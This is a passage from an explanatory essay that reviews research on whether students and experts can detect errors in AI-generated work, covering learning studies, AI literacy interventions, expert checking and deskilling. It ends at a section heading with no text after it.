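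Time can't be the whole explanation, because the Turkish students had a fixed class session and still did worse. The task probably matters too. Someone who reads an AI's essay on carbon capture can pick up facts that will be on the test, but someone who copies the answer to an equation learns almost nothing about how to solve the next one, because they skipped the practice of solving it. This would explain why losses appear in math and why the Middlebury students gained on tests about what they had read. But Strömberg and colleagues found their largest losses in subjects like politics and geography, so the difference between tasks doesn't fully explain the results.

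Incentives also differed. At Middlebury, each correct test answer and each point for essay quality earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes, so students had a reason to learn as well as to hand in a good essay. A teenager doing homework gets a grade for it right away, while the exam may be weeks away. In Contractor and Reyes's model of effort, students who care less about knowledge are more likely to delegate.

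The design of the tool also matters, at least for students who would otherwise ask for answers. GPT Tutor prevented the loss that GPT Base caused. But grades still fell with the Maryland tutor, even though it was built for its courses and could be set to tutor. Students who find the hints tiresome can also open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. According to Strömberg and colleagues, free or cheap tutoring tools are already available in China, but most students there don't choose them.

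Short experiments may miss losses that build up over time. In the Chinese records, the loss was small in the first month and kept growing for about half a year, as students got better at outsourcing and fell further behind. But longer use isn't always harmful. In a trial in Sierra Leone that Contractor and Reyes include in their average, the LearnLM Team had teachers use a guided version of Google's Gemini in half of their math lessons for eight weeks. Students scored 0.26 SD higher on a test without AI. De Simone and colleagues found a similar gain in English in Nigeria. In both studies, teachers guided most of the students' AI use, which may matter more than how many weeks it lasted.

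All of these studies used AI that is now out of date. Bastani and colleagues and Fischer and colleagues used GPT-4, and Contractor and Reyes and the Maryland researchers used GPT-4o. The Chinese students had the versions of Doubao, DeepSeek and other chatbots that were available up to June 2025. Even GPT-5, which Liu, Christian and colleagues used, is well behind the systems students have in late 2026.

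It is unclear whether better AI would improve or worsen the results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pools many earlier studies, found no reliable difference between model versions, perhaps because the assignments rarely needed more than the older models could do. A newer system makes fewer mistakes when it explains omitted variables to a statistics student. But it can also turn her data file into a finished report in a few minutes, whereas a student using GPT-4 often had to catch its errors, or at least assemble the report herself.

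## Whether students can check what the AI gives them

Step 4 of the argument is that catching an AI's mistakes takes knowledge of the subject, and step 5 is that students who rely on AI don't have enough of it. Several teams have tested step 4 by showing people flawed AI answers. Another experiment tested how well people could find errors after learning with AI, which is relevant to step 5.

### Why beginners miss mistakes

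Suppose a chatbot makes the common mistake of telling a statistics student that p = 0.03 means there is a 97% chance that a new teaching method works. The p-value means that if the method had no effect, chance alone would 3% of the time produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. A student who has learned this definition will notice that the chatbot's claim doesn't fit it. A beginner knows nothing that conflicts with the claim, which reads as smoothly as the correct sentences around it, so she has no reason to look up the right definition in her textbook.

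*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often learners catch a chatbot's factual errors. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific errors about the topic people were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and were free to use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

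People had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

The 15% probably understates how often people avoided being misled, since someone can doubt an answer without reporting it. About 28% of all answers were right. If everyone misled by an error got the problem wrong, and everyone else did as well as the group without errors (about 63% right), then people avoided being misled about 44% of the time (0.44 × 63 ≈ 28). The chatbot would still have misled them more than half the time. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap of more than 30 points, but probably not all of it.

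Participants' accounts show why they didn't check the chatbot's answers. Some looked an answer up only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which works badly for people who know little or have learned something wrong. Others, especially those new to the topic, assumed the chatbot knew better. Tiffany Li, who led the research, thinks chatbots seem competent because they sound eloquent and confident. People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

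People who knew less statistics beforehand lost more accuracy when they encountered errors, which supports step 4. But Stevens News describes two other groups, people with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers, as less likely to report errors. Knowing some statistics may therefore have helped people mainly by letting them solve the problem despite a bad answer. Women also lost more accuracy than men, for unclear reasons.

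AI tutors usually make fewer mistakes than Li's chatbot, which was designed to make them. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors found factual errors in only five of 3,617 messages that an AI had drafted for a trial in UK classrooms. The rate was higher in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), where 7% of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a mock statistics exam contained an error. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was faulty, compared with under 3% on right answers. Students who had misunderstood a question were therefore more likely to get faulty feedback on it, and they were probably less able to notice the errors.

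### When students do notice

Students can sometimes learn even from faulty feedback. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve math problems and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got accurate AI feedback, one got feedback with errors half the time, one got feedback that always contained errors, and one got no feedback. The always-accurate and always-faulty groups both improved more than the group that got no feedback.

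The researchers suggest that people noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Those who always got faulty feedback did spend longer on the problems than those without feedback, and they were more confused. The faulty feedback may also have contained some useful steps. The tests before and after used identical questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could solve new problems.

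The researchers did not report a significant improvement for the group that got faulty feedback half the time. This group's experience was the closest to using an ordinary chatbot, which is right often enough that people come to trust it. The result is a reason not to take much comfort from the gains in the group with constant errors, though it doesn't prove that occasional errors do more harm than constant ones.

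People who knew more math beforehand were better at spotting faulty feedback. This supports step 4 more directly than Li's results do, because it links knowledge to noticing errors. However, prior knowledge did not clearly affect how much the feedback helped or harmed people's learning.

Students who have studied a subject can be quite good at checking AI's work in it. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked 38 engineering students to judge four GPT-5.1 solutions to basic problems in mechanics and electromagnetism. All had taken or were taking a course in at least one of the two subjects. They rejected the two wrong solutions 92% of the time and the two correct ones 21% of the time, so about 86% of their judgments were right.

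Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" wrong solutions. That seems too harsh for these numbers, although the survey made checking easier than it usually is. Students had to decide whether each short solution was correct, whereas a student trying to finish her homework has to think to check it without being asked. The survey also had no comparison group of students who hadn't taken the courses, so it can't show how much the courses helped.

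The most frequent AI users made more wrong judgments. Frequent use may make people less careful, or weaker students may use AI more. The study had 38 students and four questions, so neither explanation is well supported.

The survey's wrong solutions also show that asking the AI again is an unreliable way to check an answer. When Deutsch and Oca put each of the two questions to GPT-5.1 in 100 separate conversations, it chose the same wrong answer most of the time. A student who asked twice would probably have become more confident in the mistake.

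Younger students may have trouble telling a good explanation from a vague one, even when neither contains a false statement. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) had 63 French students aged 14 and 15 work on six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5, a system far behind current ones. The students rated each answer's usefulness, and the researchers separately sorted the answers into clear explanations and vague or superficial ones. Students gave one of the top two ratings to 71.4% of the vague answers and 75.9% of the clear ones, and were statistically no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart.

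This result is weaker than it looks because students had only three ratings to choose from, and the middle one was for general or incomplete answers. A student who gave that rating to a vague answer was arguably right, but the researchers counted it as accepting the answer. The students' behavior is better evidence that they weren't checking much. Only 14 of the 63 ever asked a follow-up question, and students asked one only about a third of the time after rating an answer unsatisfactory.

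Students who felt more confident about a topic beforehand were slightly worse at judging the AI's answers. Abdelghani and colleagues take this to mean that subject knowledge didn't protect students from misjudging answers. But they measured knowledge only by asking students how confident they were, and a student can be confident about a topic without knowing much.

### Finding errors after learning with AI

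In all of these studies, people judged AI's answers with the knowledge they already had. Step 5 also depends on whether people who learn with AI end up less able to find errors. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on other jobs while it waits for one to finish.

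None of the programmers had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Everyone got instructions and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. In early pilots on another recruitment site, at least a quarter of the group without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin switched sites and checked screen recordings.

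Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It covered the skills that Shen and Tamkin thought people need to supervise AI-written code: finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind the library. None of the questions required writing code.

The group with AI scored 50% and the group without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations. A drop that size would take someone from the middle of the group without AI to below about 77% of that group. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

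The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. This may be because the AI group had less practice. During the tasks, the typical person ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors taught people how Trio works. For example, if a programmer calls certain functions without the keyword "await", those functions never run and Python displays a warning. Someone who has worked out what the warning means is likely to spot a missing "await" in other code too. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, and the quiz had only 14 questions, so the size of the debugging gap is uncertain.

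Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked. The groups they report include 24 of the 26 users.

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then came to rely on it for all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
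| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| No AI | 26 | 67% | about 25 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz. The 12 in the next three averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% average for people without AI. So the AI users' lower overall average came entirely from the first 12. The other 12 may still have learned less than they would have without AI, because they may have been better programmers who would otherwise have scored well above 67%. Anthropic also notes that the analysis doesn't establish that the way people used AI caused their scores.

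The two people who scored 86% started out much like those who handed everything over. They had the AI write the code and put it into their own files, but then asked questions until they understood it. Two people are far too few to show that this method works, but their scores are what we would expect if people can learn from an AI's solution by treating it as a worked example.

The people who had the AI check their code did worst and were the slowest. They used it actively, sending up to 15 messages each, but had it solve their problems instead of using it to understand them. That left them with little practice in finding errors themselves. Some may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling.

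Nearly all the participants had been coding for at least four years, but they didn't know the library they were learning. The result suggests that general experience in a field doesn't fully protect people when they learn a new part of it with AI. First-year students lack both the general experience and the specific knowledge, so they might lose more, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

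The quiz came right after the tasks, so it measured performance more than lasting learning. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to study code that already worked. Afterwards, some participants who had AI said they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the details. A programmer who needed Trio for her job might have been more careful.

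### Warnings and chatbots that express doubt

Designers could try to make AI answers easier to check. Li's team tested two ways of doing this in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), one of which was a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners became better at detecting errors of logic, perhaps because a bad inference is easier to see in a short answer. But a short answer can still contain a false fact, and learners didn't consult other sources any more often.

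The other chatbot always expressed uncertainty. People adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and colleagues suggest making the uncertainty signal more credible and keeping learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. A chatbot that sounds unsure about everything gives a beginner a reason to be careful, but it doesn't tell her which answers to check. If she stops relying on it, she also loses its help when it is right.

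A chatbot that sounded unsure only when it was likely to be wrong would be much more useful. But designers would have to make its confidence match its accuracy, and students might check too little whenever it sounded sure.

General warnings can also change what students do without making them better at checking. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were solving equations with a computer tutor in which a cartoon fox gave hints. Some students saw a message saying that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw one telling them only to read its hints carefully.

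The warned students asked for more hints, an average of 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. They didn't make significantly fewer mistakes in their own work or spend significantly more time on each step. The fox never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped students catch one. Asking a tutor for more help is an odd response to a warning that it is unreliable. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that students may have wanted to clarify hints they doubted, or may have become more aware of their own uncertainty.

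### Whether general AI literacy is enough

Schools could also teach AI literacy, meaning how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them well. If that were enough for students to check what the AI gives them, they wouldn't need to know much about the subject itself, and step 4 would be wrong.

Reading a short text about ChatGPT's limitations doesn't seem to make students less likely to accept its wrong answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian high school seniors eight math puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students had first spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The others had read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Across both groups, students accepted 52.1%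 of the wrong answers.

To judge how well people check answers, we need to know how often they reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Someone who rejects everything catches every error without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Students | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian seniors, brief introduction only | 44% | 19% | 25 points |
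| Estonian seniors, AI literacy text | 51% | 37% | 14 points |
| Engineering students judging GPT-5.1 | 92% | 21% | 71 points |

The text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general. They rejected more right answers, a statistically significant rise, but the rise in rejected wrong answers was not significant. With only 36 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance, though those used simulated AI systems instead of chatbots. The engineering students, who had studied the subject, were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they did a different task, so the comparison is rough.

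The Estonian students who rejected a wrong answer then had to solve the puzzle themselves, choosing from the four remaining options. They chose correctly in 22 of 69 cases, or 32%, when guessing would have given 25%. The puzzles were meant for seventh- and eighth-graders but required careful reasoning, which most of these older students couldn't or didn't do.

A longer course with practice looks more promising. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Students learned why AI can give incomplete or incorrect answers, and practiced judging and improving prompts on topics unrelated to the later test. Two days later, they and students who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half the prompts left out important information.

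The 76 students from the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while the 40 others used 66.7%. When the workshop students used one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3.

These results are encouraging for two hours of teaching, but whole classes either attended the workshop or didn't, so the workshop group may have been better at science to begin with. Everyone used AI on the test, so the scores measure how well students did with its help. Students could also notice what a prompt left out by comparing it with the exercise sheet. They can learn to make that comparison in any subject, but they can't use it to tell whether a fluent, complete answer is false.

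Other evidence suggests that AI literacy helps. In a study described in The Debrief's *AI Literacy*, students analyzed healthcare data with a chatbot. Those who had scored higher on a 20-question test of practical AI knowledge did better, even after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of the subject. Students' ratings of their own AI skills were not a good guide. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that when a chatbot was wrong, people with more chatbot literacy and less trust in it were more likely to reach the right answer.

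These two findings show that AI literacy helps among people with equal knowledge of a subject, but not that it can replace that knowledge. If a student reads in a chatbot's answer that p = 0.03 means a 97% chance of success, an AI literacy course may give her a reason to check the textbook. She still needs to find the right definition and understand it well enough to see that it differs from the chatbot's claim. Li's participants also had a textbook, and they still didn't report most of the errors.

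Li suggests that teachers may want to keep chatbots out of the first lessons on a concept and introduce them once students have learned the basics, for example when they are preparing for a test. This is a reasonable response to the finding that people with less prior knowledge lost more, although the experiment didn't compare early and late use. The advice would be harder to apply to homework, because students can open a chatbot at any time, including the first week of a course, when they are least able to check its answers.

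## How experts check AI work, and where they fail

Step 4 of the argument implies that experts in a subject should catch far more of an AI's mistakes in it than beginners do. When researchers gave both groups the same AI help, the experts usually understood the AI's work better, but many still missed serious errors, and some rejected correct advice.

### What experts know

Experts know more than students and organize what they know differently. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked physics PhD students and undergraduates to sort textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects they mentioned, such as ramps or springs. The PhD students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, so a ramp problem and a spring problem could both go under conservation of energy. Someone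 who recognizes a problem's type also knows which methods suit it, and notices when an AI has used one that doesn't.

Experts also have a sense of which results are plausible. If an AI reports that each extra year of schooling raises earnings by 80%, an economist will suspect a mistake before looking at the calculation, because most estimates are nearer 10%. Experts can often check a result in another way. A physicist can set the friction in a new formula to zero and see whether it reduces to the familiar formula for a frictionless surface. And they know how work in their field usually goes wrong, so they know where to look first.

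This may be why experts are choosy about what they hand over to AI. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* cites studies of researchers and journalists who were keen to give it routine tasks but hesitated to give it higher-level analysis and decisions.

### An expert and a student check the same analysis

Suppose a company wants to predict which employees will quit. It has a file on 1,000 people that shows how many hours they spend in meetings each week, how many emails they send and how often they work in the evening. The file doesn't record who quit, so an AI labels as "quit" the 150 people who have few meetings and send few emails. It then trains a model to predict those labels from all the columns in the file, and reports that the model is 98% accurate.

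Data scientists call this mistake label leakage. The "label" is the outcome the model has to predict, and here the AI made it from the same columns the model uses to predict it. The model has only learned the AI's rule, so the 98% doesn't measure how well it predicts who really quits.

A student reads the report from the beginning. The code ran, the charts look professional and 98% sounds excellent. She asks the AI whether the report meets all the assignment's requirements, and it says yes.

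The expert is suspicious of the 98% accuracy. People quit because they get a better offer or because their partner finds a job in another city, and email counts don't show that. A model predicting that nobody quits would be right about 850 of the 1,000 people, so even a useless model can be 85% accurate. Results that are too good often come from leakage, so he finds the line of code that creates the "quit" column and sees that it uses meetings and email. When he removes those two columns and runs the model again, accuracy falls to about 85%. To build a usable model, he still needs the company's real records of who left.

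The student could have found the flaw without knowing any statistics by asking, "How do you know who quit?" But she had no reason to ask that, while the expert had a reason as soon as he saw the accuracy.

### Twenty professionals and a missing column

Real experts don't always do so well. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company almost the same task. They had 30 minutes and an AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write and run the whole analysis. The instructions pointed out that the file didn't show who had left. The researchers had found that the agent, given only the instructions, produced label leakage and an accuracy of around 90% or more.

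The study classed eight people as experts and 12 as novices, based on how they rated their own experience and confidence in data science. All five data scientists were among the experts.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 12 |
| Score for understanding their own analysis | 51% | 22% |
| Score for the validity of the analysis | 59% | 50% |
| People who got as far as a trained model | 6 | 9 |
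| People whose model had label leakage | 4 | 7 |
| People who recognized the leakage problem | 2 | 0 |

The only two people who recognized the problem were data scientists, which supports step 4. But four of the six experts who had a model didn't notice that it contained the flaw. Three of the eight experts couldn't say afterwards whether the file recorded who had left, although this was in the instructions.

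Some experts hardly used what they knew. One data scientist split the work among three AI subagents, didn't look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time before he could review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said. The experts who did best explored the data themselves before letting the agent build anything, and questioned its choices as it worked.

Checking the AI's work took time. The seven participants who understood their analysis best completed 30% of the required work on average, while the others completed 76%. One data scientist got full marks for understanding but finished an eighth of the task, while two designers who knew little data science finished everything and scored zero for understanding. The company had originally used the task in hiring and given applicants several days to do it, so the experts might have caught more without the time limit.

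Everyone then reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI. More than half caught most of the mistakes they could see by reading the text. For instance, 70% objected that the analysis left out employees who hadn't adopted the software being studied. But nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlations were practically zero, such as −0.005. To catch that, they would have had to compare the sentence with the number it described.

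The study's percentages don't mean much, because its 20 participants all came from one company and rated their own expertise. The study is more useful as a set of cases showing that experts in a hurry can miss a well-known type of error when the AI's work looks finished, even if the task's instructions hint at it.

### Rejecting advice that is right

An expert can also do worse by trusting an AI too little. Chen's *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* describes an experiment in which 95 people, some of them experienced tutors, judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. AI advice made people more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 88% of the time. With AI advice, the non-tutors did better than the tutors because they followed it more closely, while the tutors often overrode correct advice.

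Someone who catches many of an AI's errors can still end up with fewer right answers than someone who accepts everything. Suppose the AI gives 100 yes-or-no answers and 12 are wrong. A tutor overrides six of the wrong answers, but also 15 of the 88 right ones. She ends up with 88 + 6 − 15 = 79 right answers, compared with 88 if she had accepted them all.

When the AI gave reasons for its advice, people rejected less of the correct advice but accepted more of the wrong advice. Students who ask an AI to explain its answer may have the same problem, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

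Whether praise is appropriate is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the tutors' "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements with the answer key. The result therefore doesn't show that expertise makes people worse at checking. Still, the tutors would have scored higher if they had recognized that the AI was very good at this task.

The pattern also appears outside tutoring. Riva and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision. Working together tended to help when the people were already better than the AI.

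Skilled people still get more out of AI in some kinds of work. In a study by Shao and colleagues that Riva and colleagues also describe, professionals worked with AI agents on tasks from various occupations. The most skilled quarter beat the agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter in 27%. The researchers measured skill with the same scores they used in these comparisons, which probably exaggerates the gap. *AI Cut Writing Time 75% but Couldn't Close the Expertise Gap* describes a Harvard Business School study with a more independent measure of skill. In it, 78 employees of a trading firm wrote investment articles: 12 web analysts who did this every day, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists. AI cut their writing time by 75%, but those who knew the subject still produced better articles.

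So experts do best when they follow the AI where it is stronger and overrule it where it is weaker, but it is hard to tell where it is weaker. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, run with the Boston Consulting Group. AI improved their performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about equally difficult. How hard a task seems to a consultant is therefore a poor guide to which AI answers need checking.

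### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

All of these studies treated people's expertise as fixed. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether months of work with AI change it. The researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms and randomly gave two-thirds of them an AI drafting tool that Google had not yet released. The others worked with their usual software.

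A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims that define what the patent protects. The lawyers drafted parts of an application after 10 days and again after 90, and those who had the AI tool could use it. At 90 days, everyone also did a review without AI. They had to correct an AI-generated patent draft that was full of errors, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean. In real patents, lawyers look for words like "must" and "essential", which can narrow the protection needlessly. Two attorneys from another firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

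| Task | Who could use AI | Effect of having had the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | Only the AI group | 0.34 SD |
| Drafting, day 90 | Only the AI group | 0.38 SD |
| Review, day 90, seven or more years of experience | Nobody | 0.45 SD |
| Review, day 90, under seven years of experience | Nobody | No average gain |

The junior lawyers' drafts improved more than the senior lawyers' while they had the AI, but only the senior lawyers were better on average at finding and fixing errors without it. Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). He thinks lawyers could improve their skills only if they already had "foundational mental models". A senior lawyer who sees the AI replace "must" with "may" knows what the change does for the client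 and can remember it for next time, while a junior lawyer may just accept it. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it fits the finding that people learn more from AI when they think about its output.

For the senior lawyers, this is augmentation. The result for juniors isn't substitution, because after three months with AI they corrected a flawed AI draft about as well, on average, as juniors who hadn't had the tool. That counts against a strong version of step 5, in which working with AI leaves beginners less able to check. But the average may hide some losses. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors in the AI group had more strong scores and more low scores than the other juniors.

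The evidence on juniors is also very thin. Only 24 did the review, and just seven of those had worked without the AI tool. Based on group sizes alone, the margin of error for juniors is roughly 0.9 SD in either direction, so they could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. The margin for seniors is roughly 0.5 SD, so their gain isn't certain either. The statistical adjustments in the paper may narrow both margins.

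Autor (2025) registered a plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, that allowed for up to 350 participants. The plan made the AI group twice as large as the other, partly because of Google's "user acquisition goals", which helps explain why so few juniors worked without the tool. Google ran and paid for the study and employs Autor's six co-authors. The law firms also do patent work for Google. Blind scoring makes it harder for any of this to bias the results.

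Of the 133 lawyers, 91 finished. People dropped out at similar rates, 31% with the AI tool and 33% without it, so dropouts probably don't explain the difference. The lawyers' experience is a bigger problem for applying the result to students, because the "junior" lawyers had law degrees and up to seven years of practice. A first-year student has much less to build on and might gain less from AI.

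### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Experts can also lose skills when they work with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study that Riva and colleagues summarize, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI, before and after the doctors began using an AI system that detects adenomas on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

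A fall of 6 percentage points in this many examinations is unlikely to be due to chance. The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to point out growths and searched less well without it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might also explain the fall. The system only detected growths, which is a much narrower job than writing a report or an analysis.

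Medical researchers call this loss deskilling, and use never-skilling for trainees who don't form the skill at all. A doctor who has found adenomas unaided for 20 years may only need regular sessions without AI to stay in practice, and a hospital can notice a decline by comparing the doctor's results with earlier ones. A trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier unaided results to compare with, and needs to be taught the skill for the first time. Ke and colleagues call the good performance that can hide this missing skill "false proficiency".

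Skills don't always fade. Riva and colleagues also describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who worked with an AI assistant. When the assistant was down, they kept part of their productivity gain. They had apparently learned something from its suggestions, as the senior patent lawyers seem to have done.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) makes an argument that applies to both dangers. If an AI's advice is usually right, following it is rational in each decision, but someone who always follows it gets none of the practice that builds expertise. Most of the experts in these studies trained before generative AI existed, so their success at checking AI work is weak evidence of how well today's students will do it in ten years, even with the same job titles.

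### How many errors get through

How much a checker's skill matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 outputs contain an error. A beginner who catches 15% of the errors accepts 8.5 of them, and an expert who catches 60% accepts 4. The 15% is about the rate at which learners reported the statistics chatbot's errors, and the 60% is assumed. If only 1 output in 100 contains an error, the beginner accepts 0.85 errors and the expert accepts 0.4.

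By this measure, a better AI helps more than a better checker, because a beginner with the improved AI accepts far fewer errors than an expert with the old one. This is a reason to worry less about students' ability to check, at least for work where an occasional mistake does little harm.

The calculation so far ignores wrongful rejections. Suppose the expert also rejects 5% of the correct outputs.

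| Per 100 outputs | 10 are wrong | 1 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the beginner accepts | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Errors the expert accepts | 4 | 0.4 |
| Errors the expert rejects | 6 | 0.6 |
| Correct outputs the expert rejects | 4.5 | 4.95 |
| Share of the expert's rejections that are right | 57% | 11% |

Most of the expert's rejections are right with the old AI, but only about 11% (0.6 of 5.55) are right with the improved AI. The expert is as skilled as before, but of every 100 outputs, 99 are now correct and could be rejected by mistake, and only one is wrong.

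How much checking helps depends on what the expert does with the outputs he rejects. Suppose he redoes the work himself and gets a tenth of it wrong. With the old AI, he leaves 4 errors that he accepted plus about 1 of his own. That total of about 5 is half as many as if nobody had checked. With the improved AI, he leaves 0.4 errors that he accepted plus 0.56 of his own, or 0.96 in total, compared with 1 if nobody had checked, so his checking barely helps. He would do better to treat his doubts as a reason to look again, and to overrule the AI only when he can say exactly what is wrong.

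The catch rates probably won't stay the same, either. As an AI improves, its remaining errors are likely to be subtler, and a checker who hasn't seen one for weeks will tend to stop looking. People also seem less willing to suspend judgment when they have AI advice. *The Capability Transfer* cites an experiment in which AI advice appeared automatically and was almost always wrong. People suspended judgment 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% of the time with it. Rewarding people for accuracy made them suspend judgment more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

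An error count also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. One wrong drug dose in 100 may be intolerable, while ten clumsy sentences in 100 hardly matter. A student or an expert who can't check everything should focus on the outputs where an error would do the most damage.

### When the AI is better than the expert

Experts often check a result by comparing it with their own. That stops working well once the AI is more reliable than they are, because when the two disagree, the expert is more likely to be wrong. Chandra and colleagues (2026) first marked several AI answers wrong in *TheoPhysEval*, a test of AI on unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, then found that the errors were in the human solutions. A student who compares an AI's answer with the one in the back of the textbook could now also find that the textbook is wrong.

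It may be happening in patent law as well. At a conference, current and former lawyers for Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often judged AI-drafted patents better than human ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. These companies sell AI or build products with it, so their lawyers aren't neutral. Blind tests also can't show whether a patent will hold up in court years later. In Autor's experiment, two attorneys' scores for the same work correlated only moderately (between 0.47 and 0.59, according to Park).

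An expert can still check some work that they could never have produced, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but if an AI answers 83 and 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm it. A programmer can run a function on difficult test cases, and a physicist can see whether a new formula gives the right answer in a simple case. The expert doesn't need to be better than the AI to run these tests, but does need enough conceptual knowledge to choose good ones. Even then, passing them doesn't prove that an answer is right in every case.

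In mathematics, computers can do much more of the checking. Proof-checking programs such as Lean verify whether each step follows from the earlier ones. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct, no matter how complicated it is or who or what wrote it. A student can therefore confirm that a proof is correct without being able to follow its steps.

But someone still has to judge whether the AI has proved the intended statement. Suppose a student wants a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which can be stated as "for every number, there is a larger prime". If the AI instead writes "for some number, there is a larger prime", it needs only one example, such as the number 2 and the prime 3. The checker will accept the proof because the statement is true, even though it isn't the one the student wanted. To notice, she has to understand what "every" and "some" mean in the statement,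 which is conceptual knowledge. In advanced mathematics, the definitions used in a statement can take years to learn.

Most coursework has no equivalent of Lean. A program can confirm that an AI computed a regression correctly, but not that the regression answers the question in the assignment. The AI that reported 98% accuracy for the "quit" model did its arithmetic correctly but answered a different question from the one the company had asked. A person or another AI had to understand both questions to notice.

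## What evidence would tell augmentation from substitution

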